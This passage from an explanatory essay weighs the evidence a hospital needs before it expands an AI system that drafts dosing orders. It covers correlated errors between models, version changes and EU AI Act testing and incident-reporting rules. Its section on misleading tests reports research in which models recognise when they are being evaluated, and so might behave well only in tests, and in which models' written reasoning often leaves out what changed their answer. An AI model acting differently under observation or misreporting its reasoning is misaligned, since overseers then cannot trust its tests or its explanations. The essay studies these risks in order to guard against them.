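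The last category is less strict than it may seem, because the standard doesn't require a hospital to explain the error. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer, so a hospital might never find the cause of a single error. It could still expand if it had an effective barrier and three months of clean drafts. If it also has good evidence that doctors make more such errors on the wards it wants to add, the comparison in the previous section would support a lower count.

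### Copies that fail together

All these counts treat each order as a separate test, but a model may handle similar orders the same way. If orders come in groups of ten that succeed or fail together, the hospital's 150,000 orders amount to only 15,000 separate tests, and the most it can claim is an error rate below one in 5,000. The hospital should count how many kinds of order the system has handled as well as how many orders.

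Expansion also makes shared faults more dangerous, because a system used across a whole hospital can repeat the same mistake on every ward before anyone notices it.

A second AI model that checks the first one's drafts may miss errors because it makes the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A hospital that uses an AI checker should test it on planted errors of the kind the drafting model makes. A fixed dose limit is a cruder check, but it is much less likely to fail for the same reason as the drafting model.

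### Models that change between versions

Evidence about one version of a system applies to the next only as far as the hospital can be confident the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this confidence matters for a car whose first version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to meet the target under their assumptions.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
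|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the new version means it needs more than a quarter of the miles driven in the original test. At 80% confidence, it needs more miles than the old version did, because the strong prior belief was about the old version and only partly carries over. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that every software version needs some road testing, since reliability does not always improve from one version to the next.

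For AI models, even 80% confidence may be too high, as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. The hospital's fix and any update from the supplier each create a new version. The hospital should freeze the version during the trial and require the supplier to announce changes. After an update, it can rerun the variants and the planted errors in a few days, then send the new version a small share of orders. If the supplier cannot freeze its model, the hospital has a reason not to expand.

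### Tests and explanations that mislead

Some models can tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at it. This matters most for systems that act on their own, like OpenAI's research agents, because a model that behaves well only in tests could pass any number of them. This possibility is one reason to be careful with OpenAI's encouraging test results for Astra.

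With a dosing system, a more likely problem is that test cases are tidier than real records, which may contain abbreviations or lack the patient's weight. The drafts that nobody carries out help with both problems, because the system receives real records in the usual format and has little to distinguish these cases from live orders.

The hospital might also ask the model why it wrote the overdose. The answer will usually be fluent, but it may be wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

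An explanation from the model can still help engineers decide what to test. If the explanation is that using pounds caused the error, they can change the unit and see whether the error goes away. Until they have done that, they should not move the case from "unknown" to "suspected" or "found" because of the explanation.

### What European law requires

The law requires much less than this. Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers real-world tests of high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. The developer (the "provider" in the Act) needs a test plan and approval from a national authority, though in most cases 30 days without a reply counts as approval. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and qualified people must oversee the test.

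The Act also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs. A reviewer can disregard a draft order only before the patient receives the dose, which nobody can reverse. The hospital would therefore arguably need a reliable check on draft orders before they reach the patient just to run the trial lawfully.

After a serious incident, the provider must report it and take immediate measures to reduce the risk. If it cannot take them immediately, it must suspend the test until it has, or end the test. Like Waymo's April condition, the article does not require evidence that the measures work. It also does not require the provider to find the cause or complete any amount of incident-free operation before resuming. Under a separate provision of the EU AI Act, the national authority can suspend or end a test itself, or require the provider to change it.

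A test can last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. A year on two wards would give the hospital 120,000 orders, too few to meet even the lowest of the three counts. A provider on this timetable cannot rely on a trial of this size being free of further anomalies, and has to find better evidence.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets the reporting deadlines. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that a link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely, and in any case within these limits after learning of the incident:

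- 15 days for most serious incidents
- 10 days if someone has died
- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The first report can be incomplete, so missing details don't justify delaying it. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This protects the same evidence that the hospital keeps by preserving its logs, and the hospital can still switch the system off.

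For AI in medical devices, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the hospital's system counts as a medical device, the overdose would probably have to be reported under medical device law instead.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the National Law Review gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The amendment did not postpone Articles 60 and 73, which have applied since 2 August 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the amendment also extended Article 60 to medical devices and some other products from that date.

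But the European Union also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Before December 2027, a provider could argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk, so it is unclear how firmly an authority could enforce the incident duties. The European Commission has drafted guidance on Article 73, with practical examples and a reporting template.

These articles fit AI laboratories' internal research less well than they fit a hospital trial. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in but may not cover future incidents of this kind. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

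A hospital can write the same duties into its supplier contract without waiting for any of this to become clear. These include prompt reports, preserved evidence and a ban on unannounced changes. The contract can also require the restart evidence that the Act leaves out.
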